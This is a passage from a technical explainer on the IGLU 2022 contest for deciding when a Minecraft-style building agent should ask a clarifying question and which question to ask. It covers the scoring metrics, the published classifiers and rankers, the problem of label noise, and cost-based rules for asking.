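The multi-turn games come closer, because an architect took the next turn after a question and could answer it. But they contain only 126 of the 1,182 questions in the two datasets, and they have no comparison group, since no other builder attempted the same step without asking.

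## Deciding when to ask

In the when-to-ask task, a program receives an instruction and the state of the world when the first worker started, and answers either "clear" or "ambiguous". It does not see the structure that the first worker then built. The correct answer is whatever the second worker decided, so the program is predicting whether one particular person asked a question.

The test set has 1,129 clear instructions and 164 ambiguous ones, so a program that always answers "clear" is right 87% of the time. The organisers needed a score that would penalise such a program.

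### Averaging over the two classes

They chose the macro-averaged F1 score. It computes F1 twice, once with "ambiguous" as the class to find and once with "clear", and takes the plain average:

macro-averaged F1 = (F1 for ambiguous + F1 for clear) / 2

The score is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so the 164 ambiguous instructions count for as much as the 1,129 clear ones. A program that always answers "clear" has a precision of 1,129/1,293, or 0.873, on the clear class, with a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.932. Its F1 on the ambiguous class is 0 because it finds no ambiguous instructions, so its average is 0.466. A program that randomly flags instructions at the rate ambiguous ones occur scores about 0.5, so 0.5 is a more natural baseline than 0.

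The best entries had an F1 score of about 0.76. In the 2022 proposal, Kiseleva and colleagues planned to report precision, recall and accuracy as well, but the organisers' papers give only the F1 scores and no confusion matrix, the table that counts each kind of right and wrong answer. The matrix below is therefore a constructed example, showing one way to reach 0.76 on the published test set.

| | Program answers "ambiguous" | Program answers "clear" |
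|---|---|---|
| Labelled ambiguous (164) | 95 | 69 |
| Labelled clear (1,129) | 68 | 1,061 |

For the ambiguous class, precision is 95/163 or 0.583 and recall is 95/164 or 0.579, so F1 is 0.581. For the clear class, precision, recall and F1 are all close to 0.94. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.760. This program misses about four in ten of the ambiguous instructions, and about four in ten of its questions concern instructions that the second worker found clear. Its accuracy is 89.4%, only two percentage points better than never asking.

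The matrix also helps interpret small differences in score. If a program makes as many false alarms as misses, catching one more ambiguous instruction and raising one fewer false alarm adds about 0.0035 to its score. A gain of one point, or 0.01, therefore means catching about three more ambiguous instructions and raising about three fewer false alarms.

### Three classifiers

Mohanty and colleagues (2023) describe three classifiers for the task. The conversion in the last column of the table uses the rule above and assumes that each classifier made as many misses as false alarms.

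| Classifier | What it receives | Macro-averaged F1 | Misses, and as many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | The instruction | 0.732 | 77 |
| Text and grid joined by attention | The instruction and every cell of the grid | 0.757 | 70 |
| Text with a description of the blocks | The instruction and block counts in words | 0.761 | 68 |

The simplest model is the organisers' baseline, which builds on BERT. BERT has already learned from a large amount of ordinary text to represent each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Mohanty and colleagues added a layer that uses this representation to choose between two labels, then trained the whole model on IGLU's instructions. The model receives only the text of an instruction, with no information about the blocks. Mohanty and colleagues call its score "F-1", but it is presumably macro-averaged like the entrants'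 scores, since Kiseleva and colleagues list them together.

Many of the gaps are in the wording, which helps explain how a program can reach 0.732 from the words alone. A classifier can also detect garbled grammar.

*When and What to Ask Through World States and Text Instructions* (Shi, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) describes a University College London entry that gives the program the whole grid and works in four steps.

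1. BERT reads the text, in which the word "architect" or "builder" marks who is speaking, and produces one vector (a list of numbers) per word.
2. A second network reads the grid. Each cell enters as seven numbers, one for each possible state, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. A 3D-convolutional layer then recomputes the numbers for each cell from the 3 × 3 × 3 cube of cells around it, using the same weights everywhere. After several such layers there is one vector for each of the 1,089 cells, and it carries some information about the cell's surroundings.
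3. Attention layers combine the two. In self-attention, words draw on other words and cells on other cells. In cross-attention, words draw on cells and cells on words.
4. The program averages the word vectors and turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which decides the label.

Cross-attention is what could connect "purple" to the purple blocks. For a given word, the network computes a matching score s for every cell and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

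weight of cell j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The word then receives the weighted sum of the cell vectors. Suppose there were only three cells, two purple with a score of 2 and one green with a score of 0. The purple cells would get a weight of 0.47 each and the green one 0.06. The two equal weights could signal that a phrase has two candidates, though the network would still have to learn to use that signal.

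The team adapted the design from its earlier model for whole dialogues, which is where the mask over cells where a player could not place a block comes from. The final decision uses only the word vectors, and the grid can affect it only through cross-attention. If those layers learn little, the model is close to a text classifier. Shi and colleagues do not report results for a version without the grid, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over BERT came from the grid input. Some of it may have come from the extra layers or from tuning over the team's 39 submissions.

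The third classifier is much cruder in its treatment of the world and did at least as well. A script counts the blocks and writes the result out in English, and the program puts this in front of the instruction before a language model reads both. Mohanty and colleagues give an example that begins "There are 4 levels. There are 15 different blocks." It goes on, level by level, with the following counts:

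| Level | Blocks |
|---|---|
| 0 (the ground) | 3 green |
| 1 | 2 purple, 2 yellow, 1 green |
| 2 | 3 green |
| 3 | 2 yellow, 2 green |

They say that the description improved the simple language model by 4%. This is a relative gain, from 0.732 to 0.761, or 2.9 points. It means the model caught about eight more ambiguous instructions out of 164. The entrant felipe_B has the same score on the leaderboard, so this is probably that team's classifier.

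### Why seeing the blocks helped so little

The task is based on the idea that an instruction's meaning depends on the world, yet neither way of showing the world to a program raised its score by as much as three points. Three explanations seem plausible, but the published results don't show how much each contributes.

The description leaves out information needed to tell whether an instruction is clear. It gives the number of blocks of each colour on each level but not their positions. Each level has 121 cells, so about 2.5 × 10²⁸ different arrangements fit the example above. One instruction was to face south and remove "the rightmost purple block", and the second worker replied, "Which one of the rightmost blocks should be removed?" The example world has two purple blocks on level 1, but the description doesn't show how they are placed relative to each other. The instruction is clear if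 they stand side by side as the builder sees them, because one is further to the right, but ambiguous if one stands behind the other, because both are then rightmost.

Counts can still help with some instructions. They can show that a world contains no blue blocks for an instruction to refer to, or that four levels have one red block each, which suggests a stack of four. But the network with the full grid scored 0.004 lower than the text with the counts, a difference of about one instruction. If missing positions were the main obstacle, the network should have done clearly better. So coarse descriptions can't be the whole explanation, unless the network had the positions but couldn't learn to use them.

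The network may well have been limited by having few examples to learn from. The training set contains 892 ambiguous instructions, spread over missing colours, directions, numbers and unclear references. Only some of these need the grid, and nobody has published how many. A network would have to learn from perhaps a few hundred cases what "rightmost" means, how it changes with the direction the builder faces, and that a tie is a reason to ask. Kiseleva and colleagues report that entrants took various measures against overfitting, in which a program memorises its training examples instead of learning something general. This shows that entrants found the data scarce, but not that more data would have helped. Training the same network on a quarter, a half and all of the data would test that, by showing whether the score was still rising at the end. Neither the organisers nor Shi and colleagues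 give such a learning curve.

The remaining explanation is that the labels are too noisy for a better program to score higher. Agreement among three annotators was only "fair". In a hypothetical set of 100 instructions, 20 might have a real gap that half of all workers notice, while the other 80 have no gap but workers still call them unclear about 4% of the time. Each worker would then mark about 13 instructions as unclear, 10 with a gap and 3 without. Two workers would disagree on about 16 of the 100, which also counts as "fair" agreement.

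A perfect program flags exactly the 20 instructions with a gap. Scored against one worker's labels, it gets 10 hits, 10 false alarms and 3 misses, because the worker noticed only 10 of the gaps and labeled 3 instructions ambiguous that had none. Its F1 is 0.61 for the ambiguous class and 0.92 for the clear one, an average of 0.76.

The best entries reached that level. The example doesn't establish the ceiling for IGLU's data, because other mixtures of obvious and debatable gaps would give the same agreement and a different ceiling. But 0.76 could be close to the best possible score on these labels, in which case a text classifier at 0.732 could gain only about three more points, whatever inputs it received.

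People would probably score worse than the programs did. If a second worker used the "unclear" label as often as the first, and their agreement was "fair", the second worker's labels would score between 0.60 and 0.70 as a competition entry. This is plausible because a program trained on thousands of labels learns what workers tend to find unclear, while any single worker has individual habits. The programs may also have learned the habits of particular workers, if the same people contributed to both the training set and the test set. Mohanty and colleagues do not describe how they divided the workers between the two.

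The leaderboard is also consistent with a ceiling on scores. Shi and colleagues list seven teams with scores between 0.751 and 0.766, a range of about four instructions, and remark that the differences are small. With 164 ambiguous test instructions, the standard error of a score near 0.76 is roughly 0.02, which is larger than the whole range. Comparisons on the same test set are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, but the ranking is still weak evidence of whose method was better. Noisy labels would lead different approaches to similar scores, but so would a gap in the data that all the teams shared.

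Label noise is perhaps the best-supported explanation, since agreement among labelers has at least been measured. One cheap check would be to have five workers label each test instruction, then score the existing programs against the majority label.

Madureira and Schlangen (2024) raise a more basic objection to learning from recorded questions. In *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, they argue that a model trained on other people's conversations is an overhearer that can only guess at what the participants understood, and that people vary in when they decide to ask. On this view, more labels of the same kind would help a model predict what workers do, but wouldn't give the builder a better reason to ask.

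### Using the builder's own uncertainty

Another approach does without the labels and has the builder ask when it is unsure what to build. Naszádi, Manggala and Monz (2023), in *Aligning Predictive Uncertainty with Clarification Questions in Grounded Dialog*, tested whether a builder's uncertainty rises where human builders asked questions. They trained ten copies of a small language model, T5, to turn a conversation and a description of the grid into a list of building actions, using only instructions that people had carried out. The ten copies vote on each step, and the spread of their predictions measures how uncertain the builder is.

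The test on IGLU's multi-turn games covered 584 turns in which the human builder built something and 83 in which the builder asked a question. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the program is more uncertain about a randomly chosen turn where the human asked than about one where the human built. Chance gives 0.5. The best measure of uncertainty, disagreement among the ten copies, scored 0.63. On the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, a different measure did best, scoring 0.65.

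The same builder's uncertainty usually rose when Naszádi and colleagues deliberately introduced problems into clear instructions. They removed the colour, removed the number of blocks, or changed the colour of a block the instruction referred to, so that the reference failed. One general measure of uncertainty rose in 92% of the pairs of original and altered instructions when the colour was missing, 79% when the number was missing and 66% when the reference was wrong. Measures aimed at the relevant part of the output rose in 95%, 88% and 83% of pairs respectively, although the researchers picked these as the best of many.

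The two results are compatible because the second compares each instruction with its own edited copy. Uncertainty also grew with the length of the conversation and the size of the structure, even where the builder performed just as well. A clear instruction late in a game could therefore leave the builder more uncertain than an ambiguous one at the start, and no single threshold separates clear instructions from ambiguous ones. The builder was also weak, with a block F1 of about 0.35 on clear instructions, so its uncertainty had causes other than ambiguity.

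Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, also found in a different collaborative task that a model's uncertainty does not match when people ask questions. They see this as a reason to doubt that human questions are good training data. It is hard to tell from the mismatch whether the model or the human is at fault, since a model that builds poorly may be uncertain about the wrong things and a human may miss a gap in the instructions. Settling this would require knowing whether the questions lead to better structures, which neither set of labels records.

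Naszádi and colleagues used the single-turn dataset only for training, so their results can't be compared directly with the contest's 0.76. The 2022 contest used a classifier separate from the builder to decide when to ask. A practical advantage of their approach is that a builder that can estimate its own uncertainty would not need one.

### Newer models and newer data

The most recent published scores on IGLU's clarity labels appear to date from July 2024, when Mohanty and colleagues reported an average of 0.76 for the three best teams. Those teams submitted their entries in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The score therefore reflects what small language models could do in 2022 and is a poor guide to current ones. Mohanty and colleagues suggested that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini might close the gap, but no paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a newer model on these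 labels. Today's models would surely read a block world better, but noise in the labels may limit how much their scores would rise. The data has also been public for years and may be in the models' training material, which is why Mohanty and colleagues recommend collecting new test sets.

Researchers have mostly built new datasets instead. *AmbiK* (2025) mentions IGLU among earlier datasets in which one person gives instructions and another carries them out, then introduces its own set of ambiguous kitchen tasks. *Beyond Single Models* (2025) also uses blocks but generates its instructions with a program, replacing exact numbers with phrases like "a few red blocks" and precise positions with phrases like "near the yellow bowl". Each ambiguous instruction is paired with a clear version, so the labels are certain.

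The closest successor, *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026), applies the same task to scans of real rooms. A model is given a 3D scene and an instruction and must say whether the instruction is ambiguous. The dataset, Ambi3D, has 22,081 instructions in 703 scenes, and 11,601 of them are ambiguous, about eleven times as many as in IGLU's single-turn dataset. Annotators also recorded the kind of ambiguity, such as whether it was unclear which object was meant or what to do with it. Researchers could use these labels to check whether seeing the scene helps with the kinds of ambiguity it should help with, which IGLU's two labels don't allow. The paper calls Ambi3D the first benchmark for the task, although IGLU's dataset has the same inputs and the same two answers. Scores on the two are not comparable, because about half of Ambi3D's instructions are ambiguous, compared with only an eighth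 of IGLU's.

### What a wrong decision costs

AIcrowd's page for the contest advised entrants against spending too much effort on the F1 score, and the organisers ranked teams by broad score bands for that reason. Another reason not to take the score too seriously is that it ignores how serious each mistake is. An unneeded question takes a few seconds of the architect's time and some patience, whereas a missed ambiguity can lead to a wrong structure that somebody has to take down.

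A builder that knew these costs could decide by a simple rule. Let p be the probability that building now gives the wrong result, L the cost of a wrong build and c the cost of a question, with both costs in the same unit. Assume that the answer removes all doubt. Building at once then costs p × L on average, while asking costs c, so the builder should ask when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

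The same instruction can call for a question in one situation and not in another, depending on how likely the builder is to guess wrong and how long a mistake takes to repair. Suppose a question and its answer take 10 seconds, and noticing and repairing a mistake takes 60. The builder should then ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above one in six. If the instruction omits the colour and all six colours are equally likely, a guess is wrong five times in six and loses 50 seconds on average, so the builder should ask. If everything built so far is green, the builder may be 90% sure that the next blocks should be green too. A guess then loses 6 seconds on average, so the builder should build without asking. If a mistake takes 300 seconds to repair, the same guess loses 30 seconds on average, and asking is better again.

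So p differs from the probability that an instruction is ambiguous, because a builder can guess correctly. A classifier trained on IGLU's labels estimates a third quantity, the probability that a worker would have asked.

The rule also shows that macro-averaged F1 is a poor measure of usefulness. The table compares the total penalty for five policies on the test set, counting one question as one unit. It assumes that failing to ask about an ambiguous instruction always leads to a wrong build. The three classifiers are constructed examples, each with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.760, and the second is the one in the matrix above.

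| Policy | Questions asked | Ambiguous instructions missed | Macro-averaged F1 | Cost if L = c | Cost if L = 6c | Cost if L = 30c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 164 | 0.466 | 164 | 984 | 4,920 |
| Cautious about asking | 100 | 89 | 0.760 | 189 | 634 | 2,770 |
| In between | 163 | 69 | 0.760 | 232 | 577 | 2,233 |
| Quick to ask | 239 | 44 | 0.760 | 283 | 503 | 1,559 |
| Always ask | 1,293 | 0 | 0.113 | 1,293 | 1,293 | 1,293 |

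Never asking is the best policy when a wrong build is no worse than a question, but asking about everything is best when a wrong build is 30 times as bad, even though that policy has by far the lowest F1 score. Between these extremes the classifiers are worth using, but their total penalties differ widely despite their identical F1 scores. A builder that asked about every instruction would annoy people long before the 1,293rd question, so c would probably not stay constant.

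Publishing the two kinds of error separately would let readers decide how much each one matters. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which trains language models to ask clarifying questions in question-answering tasks, reports both the share of ambiguous queries on which the model asks and the share of clear ones. With a larger model, the share for ambiguous queries rose while the share for clear ones rose only modestly. This shows that the model had become more selective rather than just asking more often, which a single F1 score could not have shown.

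People seem to roughly follow the cost rule. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) expresses the rule in terms of regret, the difference between what the best action would have achieved and what the chosen action did achieve. The average regret of acting now is the most a question could be worth. For the builder, it is p × L.

In the first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. They could list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. When there were many drinks, they asked more often if they did not know the customer's taste. When there were few, not knowing made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they tended to list everything instead.

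The second experiment used instructions, which makes it closer to the builder's situation. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In others, a mistake had serious consequences, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask when there were two possible actions than when there was one. A third possibility made no further difference. Serious consequences raised the rating by another 4 or 5 points. That effect is small given the difference in consequences, and the participants were rating imagined behaviour. But it suggests that IGLU's labels don't reflect how the seriousness of a mistake affects the decision to ask, since the second workers had nothing to lose from a wrong build.

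The simple rule assumes that an answer removes all doubt, which is rarely true in a real game. *Value of Information* (2026) instead calculates a value for each possible question. The program predicts the answers it might get, estimates how well it could act after each, and averages these estimates. It then subtracts the value of acting now and a penalty for asking. If the best question has a positive value, the program asks it. Otherwise, it acts.

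The second assumption is that a mistake stays hidden until the end. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar calculation but also considers users who can correct the program after it acts. With such users, asking often had no benefit over acting and accepting a correction. An architect who is watching can stop a builder after the first wrong block, and blocks are easy to remove, so for many of IGLU's instructions it may be better to place one block and wait. A question's value also depends on its content. For the four blocks east of the highest block, asking about the colour could prevent a wrong build, while asking which way is east would waste the architect's time because the compass already shows it.

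## Choosing which question to ask

In the what-to-ask task, a program receives an ambiguous instruction, the starting world and a list of questions written by workers, and has to put the best question first. The correct answer is the question that the second worker asked about that instruction.

For each ambiguous instruction, the files released by AIcrowd list candidate questions from a question bank. Each instruction has only one recorded question, so the other candidates are questions that workers asked about other instructions. For "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally", the correct answer is "Which color blocks?" A wrong candidate might be "Where do I place two green ones?", which a worker asked about an instruction to break three blue blocks and place two green ones.

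Neither AIcrowd nor the organisers' papers state how many candidates a list contains. Mohanty and colleagues (2022) wrote only that they curated a pool of questions for each ambiguous instruction. The single-turn dataset has 1,056 questions, so a list probably has no more than that. Lists presumably have more than 20 candidates, because Shi and colleagues describe selecting the top 20 and reordering them.

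### From writing questions to ranking them

The organisers first planned for programs to write the questions. In their May 2022 proposal, Kiseleva and colleagues planned to compare each generated question with the one a human wrote, using BLEU to count shared words and a second measure to compare meanings. In the contest, programs ranked existing questions instead.

Mohanty and colleagues explained in 2024 that they considered it hard to write questions in a collaborative environment, and cited the 2021 contest as evidence. That evidence is indirect, since programs in 2021 wrote the architect's messages and none of them asked questions. They also expected that choosing from a pool would be easier than writing from scratch and would give more control over the output. This was a fair concern, because the small language models of 2022 could easily have produced a question that made no sense.

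Their other reason was that methods for scoring rankings are better established than methods for scoring generated text, which is harder to score because several questions may be correct for the same instruction. But ranking has the same problem if only one candidate counts as correct, because a program loses points for picking a different good question.

Ranking also makes the task less like the builder's situation, because the correct question is always in the list, whereas a builder in a new game may need a question that nobody has asked before. The question about which three of four stacked red blocks to destroy is useful only in a world with such a stack.

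### Reading an MRR@20 score

The organisers scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, cut off at 20. If rᵢ is the position of the correct question for instruction i, and there are N instructions, then

MRR@20 = (1/N) × Σ 1/rᵢ

where the term is 0 if rᵢ is greater than 20. Suppose a program ranks the correct question 1st for one instruction, 2nd for another and 25th for a third. Its score is (1 + 1/2 + 0) / 3 = 0.5.

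With n candidates, where n is at least 20, a random order has an average score on this measure of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20) / n, or about 3.6/n. That is 0.072 for a list of 50 and 0.003 for a list of 1,056. The best entry in the contest scored 0.596, far above chance for any plausible list length.

That score doesn't mean that the program chose the correct question 60% of the time. Second and third places also earn credit, so different sets of ranks can give the same average. Here is one way to reach 0.596 on 100 instructions:

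| Position of the correct question | Instructions | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50 | 50.0 |
| 2nd | 12 | 6.0 |
| 3rd | 6 | 2.0 |
| 5th | 8 | 1.6 |
| Below 20th | 24 | 0.0 |
| Total | 100 | 59.6 |

This program puts the recorded question first for half of the instructions. Let a be the share of instructions for which the winning program did so. Each of the other instructions contributes at most 1/2 to the score, so a + (1 − a)/2 must be at least 0.596, and a must be at least 0.19. It also can't be more than 0.596. The winning program therefore put the recorded question first for between 19% and 60% of the instructions. The organisers' papers do not give the exact share.

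Reciprocal rank suits a search engine, whose users can look down the page if the first result is no good. A builder normally asks one question and waits for a reply. Ranking the right question second helps only if the builder asks that one too, after the architect has answered a first question that may have been useless. The share of cases in which the right question ranked first would have been more informative.

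### When several questions are equally good

For example, an instruction might be to destroy two purple blocks and then build three green ones diagonally. A program that ranks a question about the diagonal's direction first and the worker's question about the purple blocks second gets half credit, although an architect might have found either question helpful.

The problem is worse for common questions. Many instructions leave out a colour, so the bank probably contains many versions of "Which color blocks?" If several are in the same list, nothing in the instruction or the world shows which one this particular worker typed. Suppose that a list has k equally suitable questions and that a program puts all of them at the top, in random order. The correct question is then equally likely to be in each of the first k positions, and the expected score is

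(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / k

This gives 0.75 if the correct question has one equally good alternative, 0.61 if it has two and 0.46 if it has four. If each list contained two such alternatives, a program that recognised every suitable question could score about the same as the contest winner. Reading the training lists would show how common these alternatives are, but the organisers' papers give no count.

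A program's score therefore depends on which kinds of questions it is good at. A question about a particular stack of red blocks has few similar alternatives, so a program that finds it gets full credit. A program that correctly identifies a missing colour may get only part of the credit. ClariQ, the earlier challenge on search questions, marked several questions as relevant to each request, and Aliannejadi and colleagues measured how many of them appeared in the top 10, 20 and 30.

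### Matching words

BM25, the organisers' baseline, scored 0.341. It treats the instruction as a search query and each candidate question as a document. For each word of the instruction that also appears in the question, it adds

idf × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the question, and idf is a weight that is high for words found in few questions. The setting k₁ controls how much repeated words add to the score, and b controls how much the formula penalizes long questions. Shi and colleagues tried many combinations and got the best results with k₁ = 1.8 and b = 0.98. This value of b penalizes long questions almost as much as the formula allows.

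The instruction about the four blocks shows where this goes wrong. "Which color blocks?" shares only the word "blocks" with it, while the 16-word question about the stacked red blocks shares "four", "blocks" and "east", along with small words like "the". With an average question length of 12 words, a matching word adds 1.90 × idf to the three-word question's score and 0.83 × idf to the 16-word question's score. Ignoring the small words, the 16-word question wrongly ranks above the three-word one if the idfs of "four" and "east" add up to more than about 1.3 times the idf of "blocks". They almost certainly do, because "blocks" must appear in a large share of the questions and so has a low idf.

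The instruction doesn't contain "color", the word that identifies the right question. This will often happen when a worker asks about something the architect left out. BM25 works better when the worker repeats the unclear phrase, as in "Which two purple blocks need to be destroyed?" Workers seem to have done this often enough for the baseline to score well above chance.

### Why a simple rule beat ready-made neural rankers

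Shi and colleagues improved on plain BM25 by adding a rule for questions that share no words with the instruction. BM25 scores all of these zero, so their order is arbitrary. The team ranked them from shortest to longest, reasoning that a short question is more general and fits more instructions, while a long one has many chances to share a word with the instruction and is probably wrong if it shares none.

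The team also tried neural models. A bi-encoder turns the instruction and the question into separate vectors and compares them. A cross-encoder reads the two together, which is slower but usually more accurate, so they used it only to reorder candidates that another method had already ranked.

| Method | MRR@5 | MRR@20 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 with the shortest-first rule | 0.368 | 0.388 |
| BM25, reordered by a cross-encoder | 0.284 | 0.306 |
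| Bi-encoder, reordered by a cross-encoder | 0.262 | 0.280 |
| Bi-encoder alone | 0.203 | 0.222 |

Shi and colleagues left the reason to future research. One likely reason is that other researchers had trained these models for search, where a good result answers the query. A clarifying question doesn't answer an instruction and may not even be about the same words. The team also trained BERT and RoBERTa on IGLU's pairs of instructions and questions, with two wrong pairs for every right one, but found the dataset too small for a significant improvement.

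Another of their ideas combined ranking with generation. They trained the language model T5 to write possible clarifying questions for an instruction, added these to the instruction, and searched the bank with the longer text. The added questions could supply the missing word "color", which BM25 needs. They don't give a score for this method.

Shi and colleagues' scores are probably not comparable with the baseline's 0.341, because the team almost certainly calculated them on the training data. They report the scores to at least 15 decimal places, which is enough to work out how many instructions they averaged over. With a cut-off at 5, each instruction contributes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 or 0, all multiples of 1/60, so the score times the number of instructions times 60 must be a whole number. The smallest number of instructions that works for all four methods is 890, and the next is 1,780,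 which is more than the dataset contains. The training set has 892 ambiguous instructions, close to 890, while the test set has only 164.

This is fair to the ready-made neural models, which had never seen the data. But it means the difference between 0.388 and 0.341 doesn't measure the effect of the shortest-first rule, because the two scores come from different instructions, or at least from different versions of BM25.

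### Two rankers trained on the data

Mohanty and colleagues described two stronger methods in 2023.

| Method | What it receives about the world | MRR@20 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Nothing | 0.341 |
| Frozen DeBERTa with a grid network | Every cell of the grid | 0.536 |
| Contrastive ranker | One fact about the blocks | 0.596 |

The first of these methods uses DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, which takes as input the instruction and a candidate question, separated by a marker. DeBERTa is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, runs over DeBERTa's output in both directions and produces a summary of the text.

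Another network processes the grid. It first condenses each vertical column of cells, then condenses the resulting flat map. It handles height separately because words like "tower" refer to the vertical direction, while a "wall" can run along either horizontal one. Two final layers combine the text and grid summaries and score the question.

The training data was split into ten parts, or folds, and each of ten models was trained on a different nine. The final ranking combines their predictions, so it depends less on the peculiarities of any one model. This is useful with only 892 ambiguous instructions to learn from.

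The contrastive ranker learns by comparison. During training, it receives an instruction with the correct question and a sample of wrong ones, and a BERT-like model gives each question a score s. A common form of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log( exp(s of the correct question) / Σ exp(s of every question in the group) )

If the correct question scores 2 and three wrong ones score 1, 0 and 0, the fraction is 0.61 and the loss is 0.49. If the first wrong question scored 3 instead, the fraction would be 0.25 and the loss 1.38. Training therefore changes the model most when a wrong question scores higher than the correct one.

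Having only one marked question per instruction is also a problem for this method. If an instruction leaves out a colour and the sample of wrong questions includes "What color should they be?", training lowers the score of a good question. This may not happen often when the wrong questions are chosen at random, but it's most likely for the common gaps that a builder most needs to recognise.

The ranker receives very little information about the world. A script picks one colour at random and puts a sentence such as "There are nine green blocks" before the instruction. In Mohanty and colleagues' example, the instruction is to put a green block on top of the yellow and the two blue ones, so a count of the green blocks doesn't help to identify what is unclear. They say that choosing only one colour avoids redundant information and helps the model generalise. The randomly chosen sentence may mainly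 add variety to the training data, which the team also enlarged in other ways.

As in the when-to-ask task, the method with less information about the world scored higher. This doesn't show that the grid is useless for choosing a question, because the methods differ in many other ways, including whether the language model was trained. Mohanty and colleagues also don't report results for either method with the world left out. The difference of 0.06 is equivalent to moving about ten correct questions from below the cut-off to first place. With 164 test instructions, the standard error of a score near 0.6 is roughly 0.03, so the order of the two methods is less certain than their lead over BM25.

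The contrastive ranker is presumably the entry from craftsmanfly, the team that won the contest, because their scores match. In their retrospective on the 2022 edition, Kiseleva and colleagues report that only 10 teams beat the baseline for ranking, against 19 for the when-to-ask task, and conclude that ranking was harder. The ranking baseline may have been harder to beat, but the teams that beat it gained far more. The best ranking score rose from 0.341 to 0.596, while the best when-to-ask score rose from 0.732 to 0.766.

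### Rules for throwing questions out

Mohanty and colleagues say that some simple rules improved the rankings further. One rule drops any question that names a colour found in neither the instruction nor the world. If there are no blue blocks and the architect didn't mention blue, a question about blue blocks is probably about some other instruction. Another rule drops questions that don't overlap with the instruction. They call these rules "somewhat aggressive" but useful, though they don't compare scores with and without them.

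To judge such a rule, it helps to imagine a builder that writes its own questions. Would the rule improve what it asks?

The colour rule would do little for a builder that can see the world. It filters out pointless questions, such as which blue block to remove when there are none, but such a builder would be unlikely to ask them anyway. The rule is useful in the contest because the wrong candidate questions come from other worlds, with blocks in other colours. If all the candidates were about the same instruction and the same world, the rule would remove almost none of them.

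The rule can also remove a good question. When an instruction leaves out the colour, a builder might reasonably ask, "Should they be blue or red?", whether or not the world already has blue blocks. Dropping a correct question that would have ranked first lowers the score by as much as moving two others from second place to first raises it. The rule can improve the score only because these workers didn't often word their questions this way, so it reflects their habits rather than what makes a question useful.

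The overlap rule has less to do with whether a question is good. It would discard "Which color?", a plausible reply to "Make a tower in the corner", because the two share no words. Shi and colleagues' shortest-first rule does the opposite, moving "Which color?" ahead of every longer question without a match. Both rules can raise a score because they get rid of long questions written about a different build.

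The shortest-first rule would be poor advice for a builder, although it rests on the sensible idea that a general question suits more situations. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, the 2026 study of question answering, gives an example of a question that is too general. A user looking at a table of figures for 2018 and 2019 asks for the amount of an operating loss carryforward, meaning the 2019 amount. One program replies, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request, and the program gives a wrong figure. A program trained with the study's method asks which period the user means and gets the answer right.

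### Both decisions in one system

Mohanty and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the data could be used to evaluate the whole process, checking whether a program asks at the right time and then whether its question is appropriate. The contest scored the two tasks separately, and the ranking score covered only instructions that a worker had already marked as ambiguous.

By a rough calculation, a system that combines the classifier with a ranker might ask the recorded question for 11% to 35% of the 164 ambiguous instructions. The constructed classifier from the when-to-ask task, with an F1 score of 0.76, catches 95 of them. If a ranker puts the recorded question first for 19% to 60% of those 95, the combined system asks it for 18 to 57 instructions. The system also asks something about 68 instructions that the second worker found clear. These figures assume that the ranker does equally well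 on the ambiguous instructions the classifier catches and those it misses. They also count every alternative question as wrong, so the share of useful questions would be higher.

### Judging questions that programs write

Programs can now write clarifying questions instead of choosing them from a pool. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) describes ranking available questions as an approach that predates large language models, with IGLU as its example. It lists newer work in which language models that write questions are trained on examples, prompted over several turns, or made to compare several of their own answers to detect uncertainty. In the 2026 experiment with details deliberately left out of building instructions, the language models' questions were nearly always about the missing detail.

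No paper from 2025 or 2026 seems to have ranked or generated questions on IGLU's single-turn data, so there is no newer result to compare with 0.596. MRR would make little sense for a program that writes new questions, because those questions have no position in a list to score. Scoring them with BLEU would bring back the difficulty the organisers hoped to avoid.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* describes a training method that rewards a question if the user's reply moves a separate, fixed model closer to the correct answer. "Could you provide more context?" gets little reward because the reply contains nothing new. Two differently worded questions get about the same reward if they lead to the same reply.

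Something similar could work for IGLU if a language model played the architect and answered from the structure that the first worker left. Each question would be scored by how much its answer improved the builder's result. A question about the purple blocks and one about the diagonal would each get credit for the part of the structure it settled, regardless of which one the worker asked. The weak point is the builder, because even an excellent question would score nothing if the builder couldn't use the answer.

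## How the 2022 entries were ranked and what the winners shared

The when-to-ask and what-to-ask tasks shared one leaderboard and one set of prizes, so the organisers combined two scores into one ranking. They rounded each entry's F1 score down to the lower edge of its bin, then ranked entries in the same bin by MRR. In the examples on AIcrowd's page, an F1 score of 0.82 counts as 0.75 and 0.93 counts as 0.90.

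| F1 score | Counts as | What reaches this bin on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.90 | At most 28 misses and 28 false alarms |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.85 | At most 42 of each |
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.75 | At most 71 of each |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.65 | At most 100 of each |
| 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.50 | At most 143 of each |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.35 | Always answering "clear" (0.466) |
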